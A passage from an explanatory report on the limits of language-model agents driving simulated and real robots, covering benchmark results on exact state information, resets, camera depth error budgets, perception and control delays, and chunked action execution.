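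It seems that exact state information would have prevented Claude Opus 5.5's mistake but not GPT-6 Astra's, since the guard was already in the right place. To see which kind of mistake is more common, the team took the tests that GPT-6 Astra failed in the baseline run and counted how many of them each of the other runs solved. Some failures would become successes on any second attempt. The team estimated the share of these from another run, which added neither exact information nor retries and only stopped telling the agent when it had succeeded.

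| Run | Solved, of 91 precise failures | Solved, of 97 coarse failures |
|---|---|---|
| Second run, nothing added | 19% | 14% |
| Exact state | 21% | 34% |
| Resets and saved states | 36% | 44% |
| Both | 47% | 67% |
| Privileged | 73% | 60% |

At coarse stages, giving the agent exact state rescued 20 percentage points more failures than a plain second run. At precise stages, it rescued about two extra failures out of 91, which is indistinguishable from none, while resets rescued about 16. The agent did use the state query in those runs, so the result can't be explained by the agent having ignored the query.

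Exact state did help at precise stages once the agent had resets, raising the share solved from 36% to 47%. This is probably because the agent can learn more from a failed try when it can measure how many millimetres it missed by. The advantages interact, much as the parts of the captioning system did when workers corrected them one at a time, and a test that added only exact state would not have shown this.

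These figures come from one model, and the second run differed from the first because the agent had to decide for itself when to stop. Most of the precise failures come from three suites, but leaving out any one suite did not reverse the comparison.

### Why a second try is worth so much

Much of coding agents' success comes from running a program, reading the error and trying again. A failed test leaves the source code unchanged, but a robot's failed movement usually changes the scene and sometimes ends the task.

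In one exam task, a robot must wipe a box clean and then, without touching the potato on a tray, tilt the tray so that the potato rolls into the box. With full access, GPT-6 Astra touched or flung the potato in its first three episodes, then reset, changed the wrist angle and passed. Under Standard rules, a finger brushed the potato once as the hand regripped the tray, so the robot failed even though the potato later reached the box.

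Falls are even worse. When Claude Opus 5.5 had to carry three sheets of plywood in from a garden, it tested each part of the job in its own copy of the simulator, where it could simply reset after a fall, and it passed. In the Standard setting, it picked up two of the sheets and then drove backwards and sideways in a single command without checking the cameras on the way. The base hit a curb and the robot tipped over.

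Irreversibility matters more because the agent often can't predict what a movement will do, even when it knows where everything is. The state query returned positions, sizes and velocities, but not friction, how firmly two fingers hold the rim of a bowl, or whether a part will stay seated once the hand lets go. The agent learns these things by trying, and a single try may spoil the scene. In a task with a mug and a rack, GPT-6 Astra judged that the peg had passed through the handle and opened the gripper. As the gripper withdrew, the mug slipped off and fell to the table.

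Saved states also change the arithmetic of long tasks. Suppose a task has *n* stages, each try at a stage succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent. An agent that must begin again after every failure needs, on average,

(1/pⁿ − 1) / (1 − p)

tries at single stages before it finishes. An agent that can restore the moment before the current stage needs only n/p. For five stages at 50% each, that is 62 tries against 10. GPT-6 Astra exploited this heavily. Of the 206 tasks it solved in the run with resets, 66% ended in an episode that began from a saved state.

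Only 14% of those 206 successes came in the first episode, which means the model solved about 7% of the 391 tasks in its first episode. Under Standard rules, the same model succeeded in its first episode on 26% of the core tests. The first-episode rate was probably lower with resets because the model used early episodes to experiment, since mistakes carried no penalty. The resets thus let it search for a movement that works, in addition to giving it more attempts with the same chance of success.

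Gemini 4 Argon searched even more openly in the Privileged setting of a task where a humanoid dribbles a ball through a slalom. It restored exact states to test candidate kicks in eight parallel copies of the simulator, and it passed all 13 checkpoints. In the Standard setting, its estimates of the robot's and ball's positions were off by about 9 centimetres sideways, and in its best episode it passed four poles before time ran out.

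Retries do not solve every task. Claude Opus 5.5 used 45 resets trying to get a humanoid to open a door. It pressed, hooked and pulled the handle in more than ten ways, but the door never opened. On a task with a screwdriver, it could not tell from depth images how far the handle had rolled about its own axis, and more attempts could not give it that measurement. It used all 20 of its permitted resets without reaching a single target pose.

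A real robot can still retry after a failure that does no lasting damage, such as reaching for a cup and missing it. In a small demonstration with a physical arm, Wang and colleagues had two models guide a metal loop along a bent wire without touching it, a game in which a mistake uses up one trial and has no other consequence. GPT-6 Astra covered an average of 65.0% of the wire in its first four trials and 93.8% in its last four. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 35.0% to 62.5%. Each model had only one series of eight trials, so chance could account for some of the rise, but the results are consistent with trial and error also working on hardware when mistakes do little harm.

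Another substitute is prior practice in other scenes. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave models five practice episodes per task with a simulated humanoid, kept only their notes and code, and tested them in ten new scenes. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. The notes and code were evidently not enough for every task, as the models together loaded only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 episodes.

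*Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) explores a way to pass on what an agent learns with a simulator's advantages to an agent without them. A teacher that can read the true state attempts the task, and a student without that access then receives hints with no positions or robot commands. The student must still act on its own observations.

### Where attempts fail

Most failures come early in the task. Wang and colleagues found 264 Standard tests in which one stage accounted for more failures than any other, and in 65% of them it was the first. The first stage can involve a lot of work, because putting the first object in place usually includes finding, grasping, carrying and releasing it. The three strongest agents got further, with about 41% of their failures at the first stage, compared with 62% for the five weaker ones.

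Different agents also tended to fail at the same point. When two of the three strongest agents failed the same Standard test, they failed at the same stage 56% of the time on average, compared with the 31% expected by chance. In one task, a robot has to put three batteries into a wastebasket, one from a nearby cabinet and two from an office down the corridor. All three agents threw away the first battery and then tipped the robot over on the way to the office or inside it, though GPT-6 Astra got it upright again.

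Agents also often get stuck at the same stage of a task when the rules change. Among tasks where failures clustered at one stage in each setting, excluding those where it was the first stage in both, the two stages matched in 57% of cases, compared with 9% expected by chance. Some steps are evidently hard regardless of what the agent knows about the scene.

Stages that change a material, such as wiping, pouring or painting, failed 66% of the time once an agent reached them, compared with 45% for stages that move the robot's own body, such as walking or keeping balance, and 20% for stages that work a mechanism, such as a door or a button. These rates are not a reliable ranking of physical skills, because each kind of stage occurs mainly in a few suites and with particular robots. When the team ranked types of stage by difficulty on all suites but one and then checked the order on the one left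 out, the order held for 55% of pairs, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. Which agent controlled the robot predicted failure better than the type of stage did.

### Does the gap exclude planning?

The best argument for reading these results as a physical limit is that the instruction, the objects and the definition of success are the same in every setting. GPT-6 Astra hung the mug on its rack and rolled the potato into the box when it had full access, so it must have been able to work out what those tasks require. A general inability to understand the goal is therefore a poor explanation for why it solved 191 tasks only with full access.

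The argument is weaker for planning during a task. With unlimited resets, an agent can discover that its order of steps doesn't work and choose another. It can also recover from carelessness. In a Standard painting task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a character in five strokes and then retouched it for 38 minutes in one long stroke. The overlap and edges met the required scores, but the retouching brought the inked path to 2,048 millimetres, over the limit of 1,450. The instruction states such limits, so this was at least partly a failure to keep track of a rule. If the agent had succeeded after a reset, that success would have counted towards the 25 points that resets are worth.

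Exact state is a cleaner replacement test because it gives the agent better information without letting it start over with a revised plan after a failure. But it also changes how agents work. In the Standard setting, they mostly chose one short movement at a time and looked at the result, while with full access they mostly wrote programs that computed the motion. Coordinates may help partly because they let a model write code, which is what it does best.

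The harness also matters, even though it does not control the motors directly. With the same robots and cameras, GPT-6 Astra solved 34% of the core Standard tests in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and 22% in Anthropic's Claude Code. This 12-point difference is not much smaller than the 17-point gain from exact state, although the adapter that connected the model to Claude Code may have contributed to it. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about the same in both harnesses.

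The simulated results also cannot stand in for a real robot's, because some suites make grasping easier than it is in reality. In the rope and knot puzzles, for example, the simulator fixes a grasped object rigidly to the gripper until the pull on it exceeds about 60 newtons. The figures may also soon be out of date. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), an analysis by the robot-evaluation company Playground, found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026. In the following three months, with models newer than the ones in the exam, the leading system's odds on such tasks rose 21-fold.

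The exam's failure labels aren't enough to determine whether perception or control limits the agents more. Language models labelled the stage and cause of failures from replay videos and logs, and the main labeller, GPT-6.1 Sol, belongs to the same family as the top-scoring agent. They attributed 68% of Standard failures to control, often without specifying what kind, and only 4% to perception. The 4% figure is hard to reconcile with the controlled runs, where exact state raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 28% to 45%, eliminating nearly a quarter of its failures. In a video, a hand closing beside a cup looks the same whether the camera estimate was wrong or the arm missed.

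## Seeing precisely enough to act

The accuracy a robot needs from its camera estimates depends on the task. An open gripper is usually wider than the object it reaches for, so a robot can misjudge the position of a mug's handle by a centimetre and still grasp it. Inserting a key into a lock allows almost no error.

Recognising a key is much easier than locating it precisely enough to use. The word "key" stays correct if the key slides 5 millimetres or turns 10 degrees. To use the key, a robot needs its pose, which is three numbers for position and three for orientation. A large enough error in any one of them can keep the key out of the lock. Photographs on the web tend to come with words rather than measured distances, which probably helps explain why models learned to name objects much earlier than they learned to locate them.

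### From pixels to a grasp

A single pixel gives an object's direction but not its distance, since the object could lie anywhere along a line running out from the camera. A stereo depth camera has two lenses side by side. It finds the same spot in both images and measures how many pixels the spot shifts between them. This shift, called the disparity, is larger for nearer objects, so the camera calculates distance from it.

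*Pickalo* (Tarsi, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that picks small metal parts out of a crowded bin using a consumer depth camera on its wrist. One neural network computes depth from the camera's two images, and another outlines each part. A third compares the depth points inside an outline with the part's CAD model (a digital drawing of its exact shape) and estimates the six numbers that give the part's pose. Before the robot starts, other software lists places on the CAD model where two fingers can press on opposite sides. The robot uses the estimated pose to convert these places into hand positions in the bin, then chooses the highest-ranked one it can reach without a collision.

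An error at any step carries over into the grasp. Shiny metal reflects light differently towards each lens, so the camera may match two spots that aren't the same. It may also measure the table behind a drinking glass instead of the glass itself. *Depth accuracy for a particular application*, a support page from the camera's maker, RealSense, also lists dark surfaces, surfaces without texture, and very small or thin objects as sources of error.

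The pose network sometimes made a different mistake when neighbouring parts half covered an object in the bin. It took their sides for the object's own and placed the object too close to the camera. Tarsi and colleagues added a check that rejects any pose that puts the object closer to the camera than the measured surface.

The robot's fingers also cover the object as they close, just when precision matters most, and a stereo camera can't measure depth at very short range. *Intel® RealSense™ Stereoscopic Depth Cameras* (Keselman, Woodfill and colleagues, 2017) gives a minimum range of about half a metre for the R200, an early Intel depth camera. A robot with that camera on its wrist would have to finish its reach using older measurements. The robot must also know where the camera sits relative to the arm, because an error of 4 millimetres in that position puts every reach off by 4 millimetres,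 however good the image.

### An error budget

Geometry determines how much a matching error matters. If the lenses are a distance b apart (the baseline), the focal length is f pixels and the disparity is d pixels, the depth is

z = f · b / d.

Keselman and colleagues differentiate this to find how a small disparity error δd changes the depth:

δz ≈ z² · δd / (f · b).

When a stereo camera with a focal length of 600 pixels and a baseline of 5 centimetres views an object 0.6 metres away, the object shifts 50 pixels between the two images. A matching error of a quarter of a pixel then changes the estimated depth by 0.36 × 0.25 / (600 × 0.05) = 0.003 metres, or 3 millimetres.

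A quarter of a pixel is a realistic error, since it was the median for the R200's matching method on a standard set of test images. The error can be smaller in good conditions. Intel's *BKMs Tuning RealSense D4xx Cam*, a guide to later cameras, lists an expected error of less than 0.1 pixel for a well-calibrated camera facing a textured wall.

Orientation errors add to position errors. If a robot holds a 20-centimetre screwdriver and its estimate of the tilt is off by 2 degrees, the tip is about 7 millimetres (200 mm × tan 2°) from its estimated position.

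| Source of error | Size |
|---|---|
| Quarter-pixel matching error at 0.6 m | 3 mm |
| Quarter-pixel matching error at 0.3 m | 0.75 mm |
| Tenth-of-a-pixel matching error at 0.6 m | 1.2 mm |
| 2-degree tilt over a 20 cm tool | 7 mm |
| 2-degree tilt over a 2.5 cm key blade | 0.9 mm |
| Calibration offset in the R200's depth readings at 1 m | about 5 mm |

A key or a plug typically has a millimetre or less of clearance. The 3-millimetre depth error alone exceeds that, and the tilt of a long tool could bring the total error to 10 millimetres. Even on a short key blade, the tilt uses up most of the clearance.

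Random noise largely averages out when software fits a shape to hundreds of depth points. Halving the camera's distance from the object cuts the depth error to a quarter, as long as the camera can still measure at that range. Averaging doesn't remove a calibration offset, but if one camera has both the key and the lock in view, an offset that affects both equally cancels out because only their relative position matters. People usually finish this kind of job by feel, and a robot with force or touch sensors can do the same.

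### What specialised systems achieve

Cheap cameras are already precise enough for picking known parts out of a bin. The robot in *Pickalo* succeeded in 96–99% of its grasps over half-hour runs, at up to 600 picks an hour. Industrial systems usually need more expensive sensors and special projectors to handle shiny metal. Much of the improvement in *Pickalo* came from its depth network, which combines stereo matching with the distance cues in a single image. The network reduced noise and problems with reflections, so the robot detected more parts and bumped into fewer undetected ones.

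The result depends on having a CAD model of every part and training the outlining network on about 1,000 synthetic images of each type. Grasping also tolerates some misalignment, because the jaws open wider than the part and tend to pull it into line as they close. Insertion with the same camera would be much harder.

Training on each object is becoming less necessary. In *IndustryShapes* (2026), a benchmark of industrial components and tools, pose estimators that had never trained on an object did about as well as methods trained on it. Scores were still much lower for a thin, reflective part than for other objects.

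Sometimes a robot can't determine an object's pose from images, as with the rolled screwdriver handle in the *Embodied First Exam*. *Towards a Modular Bin-picking Framework for Handling Object Pose Uncertainties* (2026) deals with such cases by planning with a distribution of possible poses rather than a single best guess. The robot can then choose a grasp that works for every likely pose, though this won't help if the task depends on the unknown angle.

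### Recognising an object and aiming at it

General-purpose models are far less precise than these specialised systems. In *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents*, Peng, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested four basic skills separately in simulated rooms. They used their benchmark, NativeEmbodied, to compare 15 vision-language models released between 2023 and 2025.

| Skill | What the model had to do | Range of scores | GPT-4o |
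|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | List the objects in view, where each is and what it rests on or in | 67–84% | 74% |
| Alignment | Turn the view until a visible object is at the centre | 4–64% | 8% |
| Navigation | Get within 1 metre of a visible object | 19–63% | 50% |
| Planning | Complete a task in several stages with ready-made navigation | 4–73% | 59% |

The perception score includes partial credit for a partly correct list, while the other three scores are success rates, so comparing one model's perception score with its other scores can mislead. The differences between models are more informative. GPT-4o scored 10 points below the best model, o3, on perception but 57 points below it on alignment.

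Alignment is a simple task, since the object is already in view and the model has up to 15 steps to centre it. The image is 640 pixels wide and covers 90 degrees, so an object x pixels to the right of the centre needs a turn of arctan(x/320), or 27 degrees for 160 pixels. Yet in GPT-4o's closest view, the object was on average 87 pixels, or roughly 15 degrees, off centre. The model may have misread the object's position in the image or miscalculated the turn, and the test can't distinguish between these errors.

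Peng and colleagues tested which skills limited one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on longer tasks by replacing those skills one at a time. An accurate written description of everything in view barely helped. When the model had to find an object and centre it, a command that automatically aimed the view helped a lot, and ready-made navigation also helped. When it had to answer questions about a room or move things around, ready-made navigation and a list of steps helped most.

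They conclude that current models already perceive well enough. That seems right for naming objects, but the description mostly covered what the model could already recognise. If perception includes working out exactly where an object is, alignment is partly a perception task, and the models were bad at it. The result is therefore compatible with GPT-6 Astra's improvement when given exact state in the *Embodied First Exam*.

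### What true depth adds

*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, which is much newer than the models in NativeEmbodied. The model chose every movement of a simulated arm on four difficult tasks, and the experiments varied the depth information available to it.

| Information given to GPT-6 Astra | Successes in 40 trials |
|---|---|
| Colour images only | 19 |
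| Images and camera parameters | 24 |
| Images and camera parameters, with the model estimating depths before acting | 25 |
| Images and a tool that returns the exact position of a chosen pixel | 24 |
| Images and an exact depth map | 27 |

In one trial without depth, the model moved the arm too far towards a drawer handle and hit the corner of the cabinet. With the depth map, it stopped at a suitable distance and grasped the handle.

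The depth map added eight successes, and the camera parameters (the camera's focal length, position and direction) added five. Camera parameters contain no information about the objects, so part of the difficulty was apparently in calculating room coordinates from image positions. The three-trial difference could easily be chance.

In three example tasks, the model's written depth estimates were off by 1.9, 3.8 and 3.4 centimetres on average. These errors are roughly ten times the 3 millimetres in the error budget, so an ordinary depth camera would be much more accurate than the model's own estimates.

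Even with true depth, GPT-6 Astra failed 13 of the 40 trials, because the model must still work out the object's pose and find a workable movement. On a real robot, without a demonstration, it inserted a block into a close-fitting cup in two of five attempts. Zhou and colleagues describe one failure in which the block reached the opening but was slightly misaligned. In another, the model turned the robot's wrist to its joint limit before the block was in place, which a better depth estimate would not have prevented.

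### Whether more reasoning helps

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, some in text only and some with an image. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions or paths in an image made up 31%, and miscounted objects 23%. Partly hidden or overlapping objects were involved in 16% of the failed cases.

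The questions come in groups of four close variants. The strictest score counts a group only if the model answers every variant correctly four times. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, this score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

| Type of question | Average gain from more reasoning, 18 models |
|---|---|
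| Logical deduction | 30 points |
| Spatial reasoning | 13 points |
| Reading text in images | 6 points |
| Arrows and pointers | 2 points |
| Counting objects | 2 points |

A plausible explanation is that reasoning works on what the model has already extracted from the image, so it can combine those facts but can't easily recover a missing one. Questions about which object is in front of another depend partly on extracting facts and partly on combining them, and their gain from reasoning falls in between.

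The evidence from simulated robots is similar but less consistent. More reasoning made no major difference to how Claude models performed on Anthropic's simulated arm. When Peng and colleagues turned on a thinking mode for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, perception and planning improved, but alignment and navigation got worse. However, o3, the best model at alignment, is a reasoning model, so training a model to reason doesn't seem to harm its aim.

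Vision has improved more from new models than from extra reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's strict score on vision was 73.9% at its highest reasoning effort. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 90.2%, and scored 83.7% even at low effort.

The 73% figure comes from an exam that includes only questions at least one model got wrong. More than half of the questions include an image, and an AI judge labelled the causes of the mistakes, so the figure doesn't mean that most mistakes models make in ordinary use are visual. The choice of questions can change results greatly. GPT-6 Astra answered 96.8% of the exam's questions correctly on a single try. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 visual questions that are also easy for people. When one correct answer in three tries was enough, the model solved 65.6% of them overall and only 27.5% of those on counting. Both teams had removed questions that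 models found too easy.

Kelly and colleagues also found that people did best on the visual questions and worst on the mathematical and logical ones, while models did the reverse. Narayanan's objection about unrepresentative tasks applies to this apparent example of Moravec's paradox too, because a question qualified only if at least one model got it wrong.

### Moving to see better

Unlike a model answering questions about a photograph, a robot can move the camera or pick up the object and turn it around. Roboticists call this active perception.

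The bin-picking robot in *Pickalo* views the bin from points spread over a hemisphere above it, each as far as possible from the earlier ones. If two pose estimates agree to within 7.5 millimetres and 10 degrees, the software treats them as estimates of the same part and averages them. It makes a part available for grasping only after at least two sightings, and discards an estimate that later views do not confirm. The extra views reduce noise and occlusion.

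That camera follows one fixed routine that suits every bin, so placing it takes no reasoning. In an unfamiliar room, an agent has to work out what it doesn't yet know. In a NativeEmbodied task, the model had to count the ladles in a room and answered one when there were two, because it stopped exploring too soon. It may have recognized everything in view flawlessly. The coding agent in *CaP-X* made the same kind of decision well when it backed away from a radio to get a better look.

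Measuring what is in view is therefore part of perception, while deciding where to look next is largely reasoning. The replacement test doesn't cleanly separate the two, because exact state both improves an agent's measurements and removes the need to search. Some of the benefit of exact state in the *Embodied First Exam* may therefore reflect poor decisions about where to look. The depth maps that Zhou and colleagues supplied come closer to testing measurement alone, because they cover only what the cameras already show.

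## Acting in time

A robot acts some time after its camera has measured an object's position. The delay does no harm if nothing moves, so a robot can take as long as it needs to study a key on a table. If the object or the robot is moving, the measurement is out of date by the time the robot acts, and a sharper camera doesn't help.

### Feedback and delay

A feedback loop measures the gap between where the hand is and where it should be, commands a movement to shrink the gap, and measures again. This can make up for much of what the robot doesn't know. For example, a robot that doesn't know how heavy a pan is can still lift it to the right height, because each new measurement shows how far it still has to go.

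Delayed measurements can make a robot correct an error it has already fixed. Suppose a hand is 10 centimetres short of its target, and at every step the controller moves it by the whole of the last measured error. With fresh measurements, the hand arrives in one step. If each measurement is one step old, the hand still arrives in one step, but the controller then uses the old 10-centimetre error and moves it 10 centimetres too far. The hand keeps swinging from one side of the target to the other. If the controller corrects only half the measured error each time, the hand overshoots by 2.5 centimetres and then settles. But smaller corrections make the hand slower to recover from a knock.

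When the object moves, the robot also reaches for where the object was. The error is the object's speed multiplied by the delay, so a half-second delay puts the robot 10 centimetres off for an object on a belt moving at 0.2 metres a second.

| Part of the system | Typical time per update | Distance the belt moves |
|---|---|---|
| Joint control | 1–5 ms | 0.2–1 mm |
| Trained policy, sending movement targets | 5–33 ms | 1–7 mm |
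| VLA, computing a new set of movements | 40–320 ms | 0.8–6.4 cm |
| GPT-6 Astra, one call in a walking test | 40 s | 8 m |

BLOG@CACM's *Why Dexterous Hands Matter for Embodied AI* gives the control range for dexterous hands and allows another 10 to 20 milliseconds for perception. Trained policies range from 30 updates a second for Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid to 200 for Figure's *Helix*.

A high command rate doesn't guarantee a quick response. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a policy that takes 100 milliseconds to compute a series of movements, which the robot carries out at 50 a second. The first movement relies on an image that is already 100 milliseconds old, and the image is 20 milliseconds older for each movement after that, until a new series arrives.

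### Forty seconds per decision

The 40-second figure comes from *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), by a team at the robotics company Galbot. In one test, GPT-6 Astra had to get a simulated humanoid across an obstacle course. The model replaced PASSAGE, a trained motion generator, and passed its movements to the tracking controller that PASSAGE uses. Each reply described half a second of motion in 25 frames of 65 numbers each, including the positions and speeds of 29 joints.

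PASSAGE reached the goal in 13.18 seconds. GPT-6 Astra made five attempts in a row, with notes from the earlier ones, and never reached it. On the first, the robot got about 1.6 metres closer to the goal and fell. On the next three, it stayed upright but made almost no progress. Before the fifth, the team gave the model a recording of a walk from another course. The robot then stayed upright for the full 30 seconds but stopped 6.5 metres short of the goal.

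Those 30 seconds of movement took 250 model calls averaging 39.86 seconds each, or nearly three hours in total. The robot moved for an average of 0.12 seconds per call, so the model was about 330 times too slow to control it in real time. PASSAGE takes about 0.08 seconds to plan.

However, the simulator paused during every call, so delay did not cause these failures. The Galbot team attributes them partly to the difficulty of producing numbers that together describe one coordinated movement, since the speed of the body has to match the posture of the legs. The five attempts were a single learning sequence on one course, so they can't reliably predict how often the model would fail elsewhere.

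### When the world doesn't wait

The *Embodied First Exam* tests the effect of delay more directly, by offering 54 of its core tasks in two versions, one where the simulation waits for the agent and a Realtime one where it doesn't. In the Realtime version, the agent sends movements to a queue. If the queue runs out, the robot holds its last target while the rest of the simulation continues.

| Model | Solved, world waits | Solved, world keeps running |
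|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23 of 54 | 17 of 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15 of 54 | 5 of 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 of 54 | 4 of 54 |

The three strongest agents combined lost nearly half their successes when the simulated world kept running. The share of tests that none of the eight agents solved rose from 50% to 63%. The Realtime version is somewhat lenient, because Wang and colleagues slowed the clock when the simulator could not keep up, in some cases to half speed.

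Pausing the world while a model thinks shows roughly what it could do if it thought instantly. Pausing raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate by about 11 percentage points, but resets helped more. On 50 of the Realtime tests, its success rate was 30% under normal rules, 38% with exact state, 64% with resets and saved states, and 80% with both. The clock kept running in all four runs. With full access to the simulator, where the agent decides when time advances, the rate was 84%. GPT-6 Astra could therefore act in time on most of these tasks once it had rehearsed them and knew where everything was.

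The comparison is rough, because each agent made only one attempt per test and could change its method when the clock was running. Tasks with moving objects are also hard for reasons other than delay. In one, the robot had to catch a ball in a cup, toss it up and catch it again. All eight agents failed even when the simulation waited for them, and seven made the first catch but missed the second.

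### Sending movements in chunks

Engineers have several ways to keep a robot moving while a slow model computes. The simplest is to have the model produce a short series of future movements, called a chunk, each time it runs. The robot carries out part of the chunk and then calls the model again for another.

If the robot stops to wait for each new chunk, the average age of the image behind a movement, in control steps, is

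(H − 1)/2 + L,

where H is the number of movements the robot uses from each chunk and L is the time one call takes. At 20 steps a second, with five movements per chunk and a call of 100 milliseconds (two steps), the average age is four steps, or 200 milliseconds. Half of that comes from the chunk itself and would remain if the model answered instantly.

In *VLALagBench*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the delay by adding it to simulated arms handling moving targets. They mainly used π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. With a target moving at 0.1 metres a second, a 100-millisecond delay cut the success rate for setting a bowl on a moving plate from 71.5% to 40.5%. The rate for picking a bowl off a moving cabinet fell less, from 86.5% to 74.0%. When the targets barely moved, even a 200-millisecond delay changed success rates by only a few percentage points.

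Old images and pauses each caused losses. Old images mattered most when the robot set down the bowl, which had to land within a 3-centimetre zone around the plate's centre. They did less damage when the robot dropped a package into a moving basket, because the basket's opening was 12.2 centimetres wide. In that task, the pauses made the arm fall behind, with a 200-millisecond delay slowing its approach by 34%.

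Computing the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one removes the pauses. With the basket moving at 0.1 metres a second and a delay of 200 milliseconds, this raised π0.5's success rate from 48.5% to 81.5%, even though the images it acted on were as old as before on average. Another policy, GR00T N1.7, improved only from 30% to 32%. It also struggled when the basket was almost still but in an unfamiliar position, so timing was not its main problem.

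When chunks overlap, the new one may not fit with the old one. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, give the example of an old chunk that takes the hand above an obstacle and a new one that takes it below. Switching halfway causes a violent jerk, and averaging the two can steer the hand towards the obstacle. Their method keeps the movements that the robot will make while the new chunk is being computed, then fills in the rest of the chunk to match, following the old plan less closely for later movements. A robot using this method could light a match despite delays of more than 300 milliseconds, and it moved 20% faster than one that stopped to wait.

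Training can also prepare a policy to act on old images. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) compared four remedies at delays of up to 20 control steps. Of the remedies that involve training, simulating the delay during training was the most robust, and it adds no computation when the robot runs.

A robot can't react to changes while it carries out a chunk. If someone moves the cup just after the camera has taken its picture, the robot keeps reaching for the old place until a new chunk arrives, even if the chunks join smoothly. Faster computation doesn't fully solve this. On a benchmark of moving objects described in *Overcoming Dynamics-Blindness* (2026), the fastest model, DynamicVLA, succeeded in 44.9% of trials, while the much slower π0.5 managed 56.9%. A good policy also has to predict where the object will move during each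 chunk. Success dropped more steeply with objects that sped up than with those that moved steadily, even though the steady ones were often faster.

Such predictions are still unreliable. *DSDyn-VLA* (2026) tested policies on nine simulated tasks, such as picking from a conveyor, grasping a rolling ball and inserting a cylinder into a moving hole. The best policy averaged 48.4%.

### A slow model and a fast policy

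A second answer is to split the system by speed. In Figure's *Helix*, a large vision-language model guides a fast policy with 80 million parameters, about a ninetieth as many as the large model. The policy receives the camera images and joint readings directly, so it can follow a moving object without waiting for the large model to update. The two run on separate processors inside the robot. During training, Figure gave the large model older inputs than the policy to match the delay in actual operation.

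The main benefit of the split is that the large model can grow without slowing the robot's reactions. In *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026), the vision-language model took from 53 to 193 milliseconds as its size increased, while the fast part still took about 50 milliseconds, including image processing. The split alone made success slightly lower than when the robot waited for both parts. Training the fast part on the out-of-date guidance it would receive in use raised success by 3.2 to 7.2 percentage points over the same split system without that training.

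When a robot pairs a large, slow model with a small, fast policy, the policy can react in time but is less able to interpret the situation. Black and colleagues note that such designs limit the size of the fast component and need their own training method. If a child reaches into the robot's path, the policy can respond well only if its training covered something similar. The large model might interpret the situation correctly, but its output arrives later.

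### Writing the controller in advance

A coding agent can use the same division of labour by writing the fast part itself. In the *Embodied First Exam*, when the simulation waited for the agents, they sent one short series of movements at a time in 61% of the sampled attempts. When it kept running, 97% of attempts used a program instead, and in 82% the program ran the whole feedback loop.

GPT-6 Astra won a Realtime badminton match 11–4 using a program that found the shuttlecock with two cameras, predicted its flight with a model of air resistance, and swung the racket. Between rallies, when it didn't need to hurry, GPT-6 Astra read the program's logs and improved the code.

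A program written in advance can respond only to events its author foresaw, and it lacks the model's general understanding except for what the model has turned into rules. Some movements are also too complicated to program by hand. In the exam's soccer match, agents had to control two humanoids joint by joint. With the clock running, the only win in 16 attempts came from an agent that trained a walking policy, and none of the eight attempts without a graphics processor won.

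### How much faster models will help

Trained policies already respond quickly enough to handle many slow-moving objects. Wen and colleagues estimated π0.5's delay on four systems by combining measured computing times with assumed network delays. They then simulated the bowl task with the plate moving at 0.075 metres a second, using the best chunking method for each system.

| Where the policy runs | Delay | Success |
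|---|---|---|
| On the robot (Jetson AGX Thor) | 73 ms | 84.5% |
| Nearby computer over Wi-Fi (RTX 4090) | 38 ms | 95.0% |
| Shared server over 5G (H100) | 43 ms | 82.0% |
| Distant server over a slow connection (H100) | 218 ms | 41.5% |

The slow connection hurt performance far more than the modest processor on the robot did. The shared server did worse than its delay alone would suggest because each robot could send only five requests a second. These results probably overstate the lasting effect of delay, since π0.5 learned the task from demonstrations in which nothing moved. A policy trained on moving plates might aim ahead of them.

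Faster hardware won't automatically remove the remaining delay. Black and colleagues expect processors on robots to improve, but also expect the best policies to get larger as robot datasets grow. Two-speed designs partly avoid this problem, because only the slow part has to grow.

General-purpose models that reason before answering are much further from real time. A call like those in the Galbot test would need to become about 330 times faster. Shorter outputs might provide some of that speedup, since a model that only outputs "turn left" doesn't need to write out 1,625 numbers. But reasoning also takes time, so a model that reasons longer to make a better decision acts on older observations.

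Delay is hard to classify as a limit on either reasoning or control. If a model produces the right correction too late, the robot's movement fails because the model took too long to reason. A fast policy or program can compensate for a slow model, but only for events it can handle. Unfamiliar events that require both understanding and a response within a fraction of a second will probably remain difficult longest.

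### Tasks that wait

Many useful jobs rarely require a quick response. A plate stays in the sink and a shirt stays on the bed while the robot plans its next move. In another of the Galbot team's tests, which consisted mostly of simple pick-and-place tasks on a table, GPT-6 Astra completed 49 of 50 trials without the help of a trained policy. Taking 40 seconds per decision would make such work slow and expensive for a real robot.

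A robot can't pause for its model to compute the next action while balancing, walking, catching or working beside a moving belt. Some tasks that otherwise allow pauses include moments that don't, such as tightening the grip on a mug that starts to slip. Pouring is another example, because the liquid keeps flowing while the model determines whether the glass is full.

Robots and the people who install them can sometimes allow more time for computing the next action. A factory can stop the belt for each pick, and a robot with wheels can stand still without falling over while its model runs. A robot can also put a pan down before computing where it should go. Each of these slows the work or restricts where the robot can operate, but it lets a slow model do a job that would otherwise need a faster one.

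## Contact, friction and touch

When a robot reaches for a pan, an error of a few millimetres has no physical effect while the arm is moving through air. Once the fingers press on the handle, the same error produces a force.

### What changes at the moment of contact

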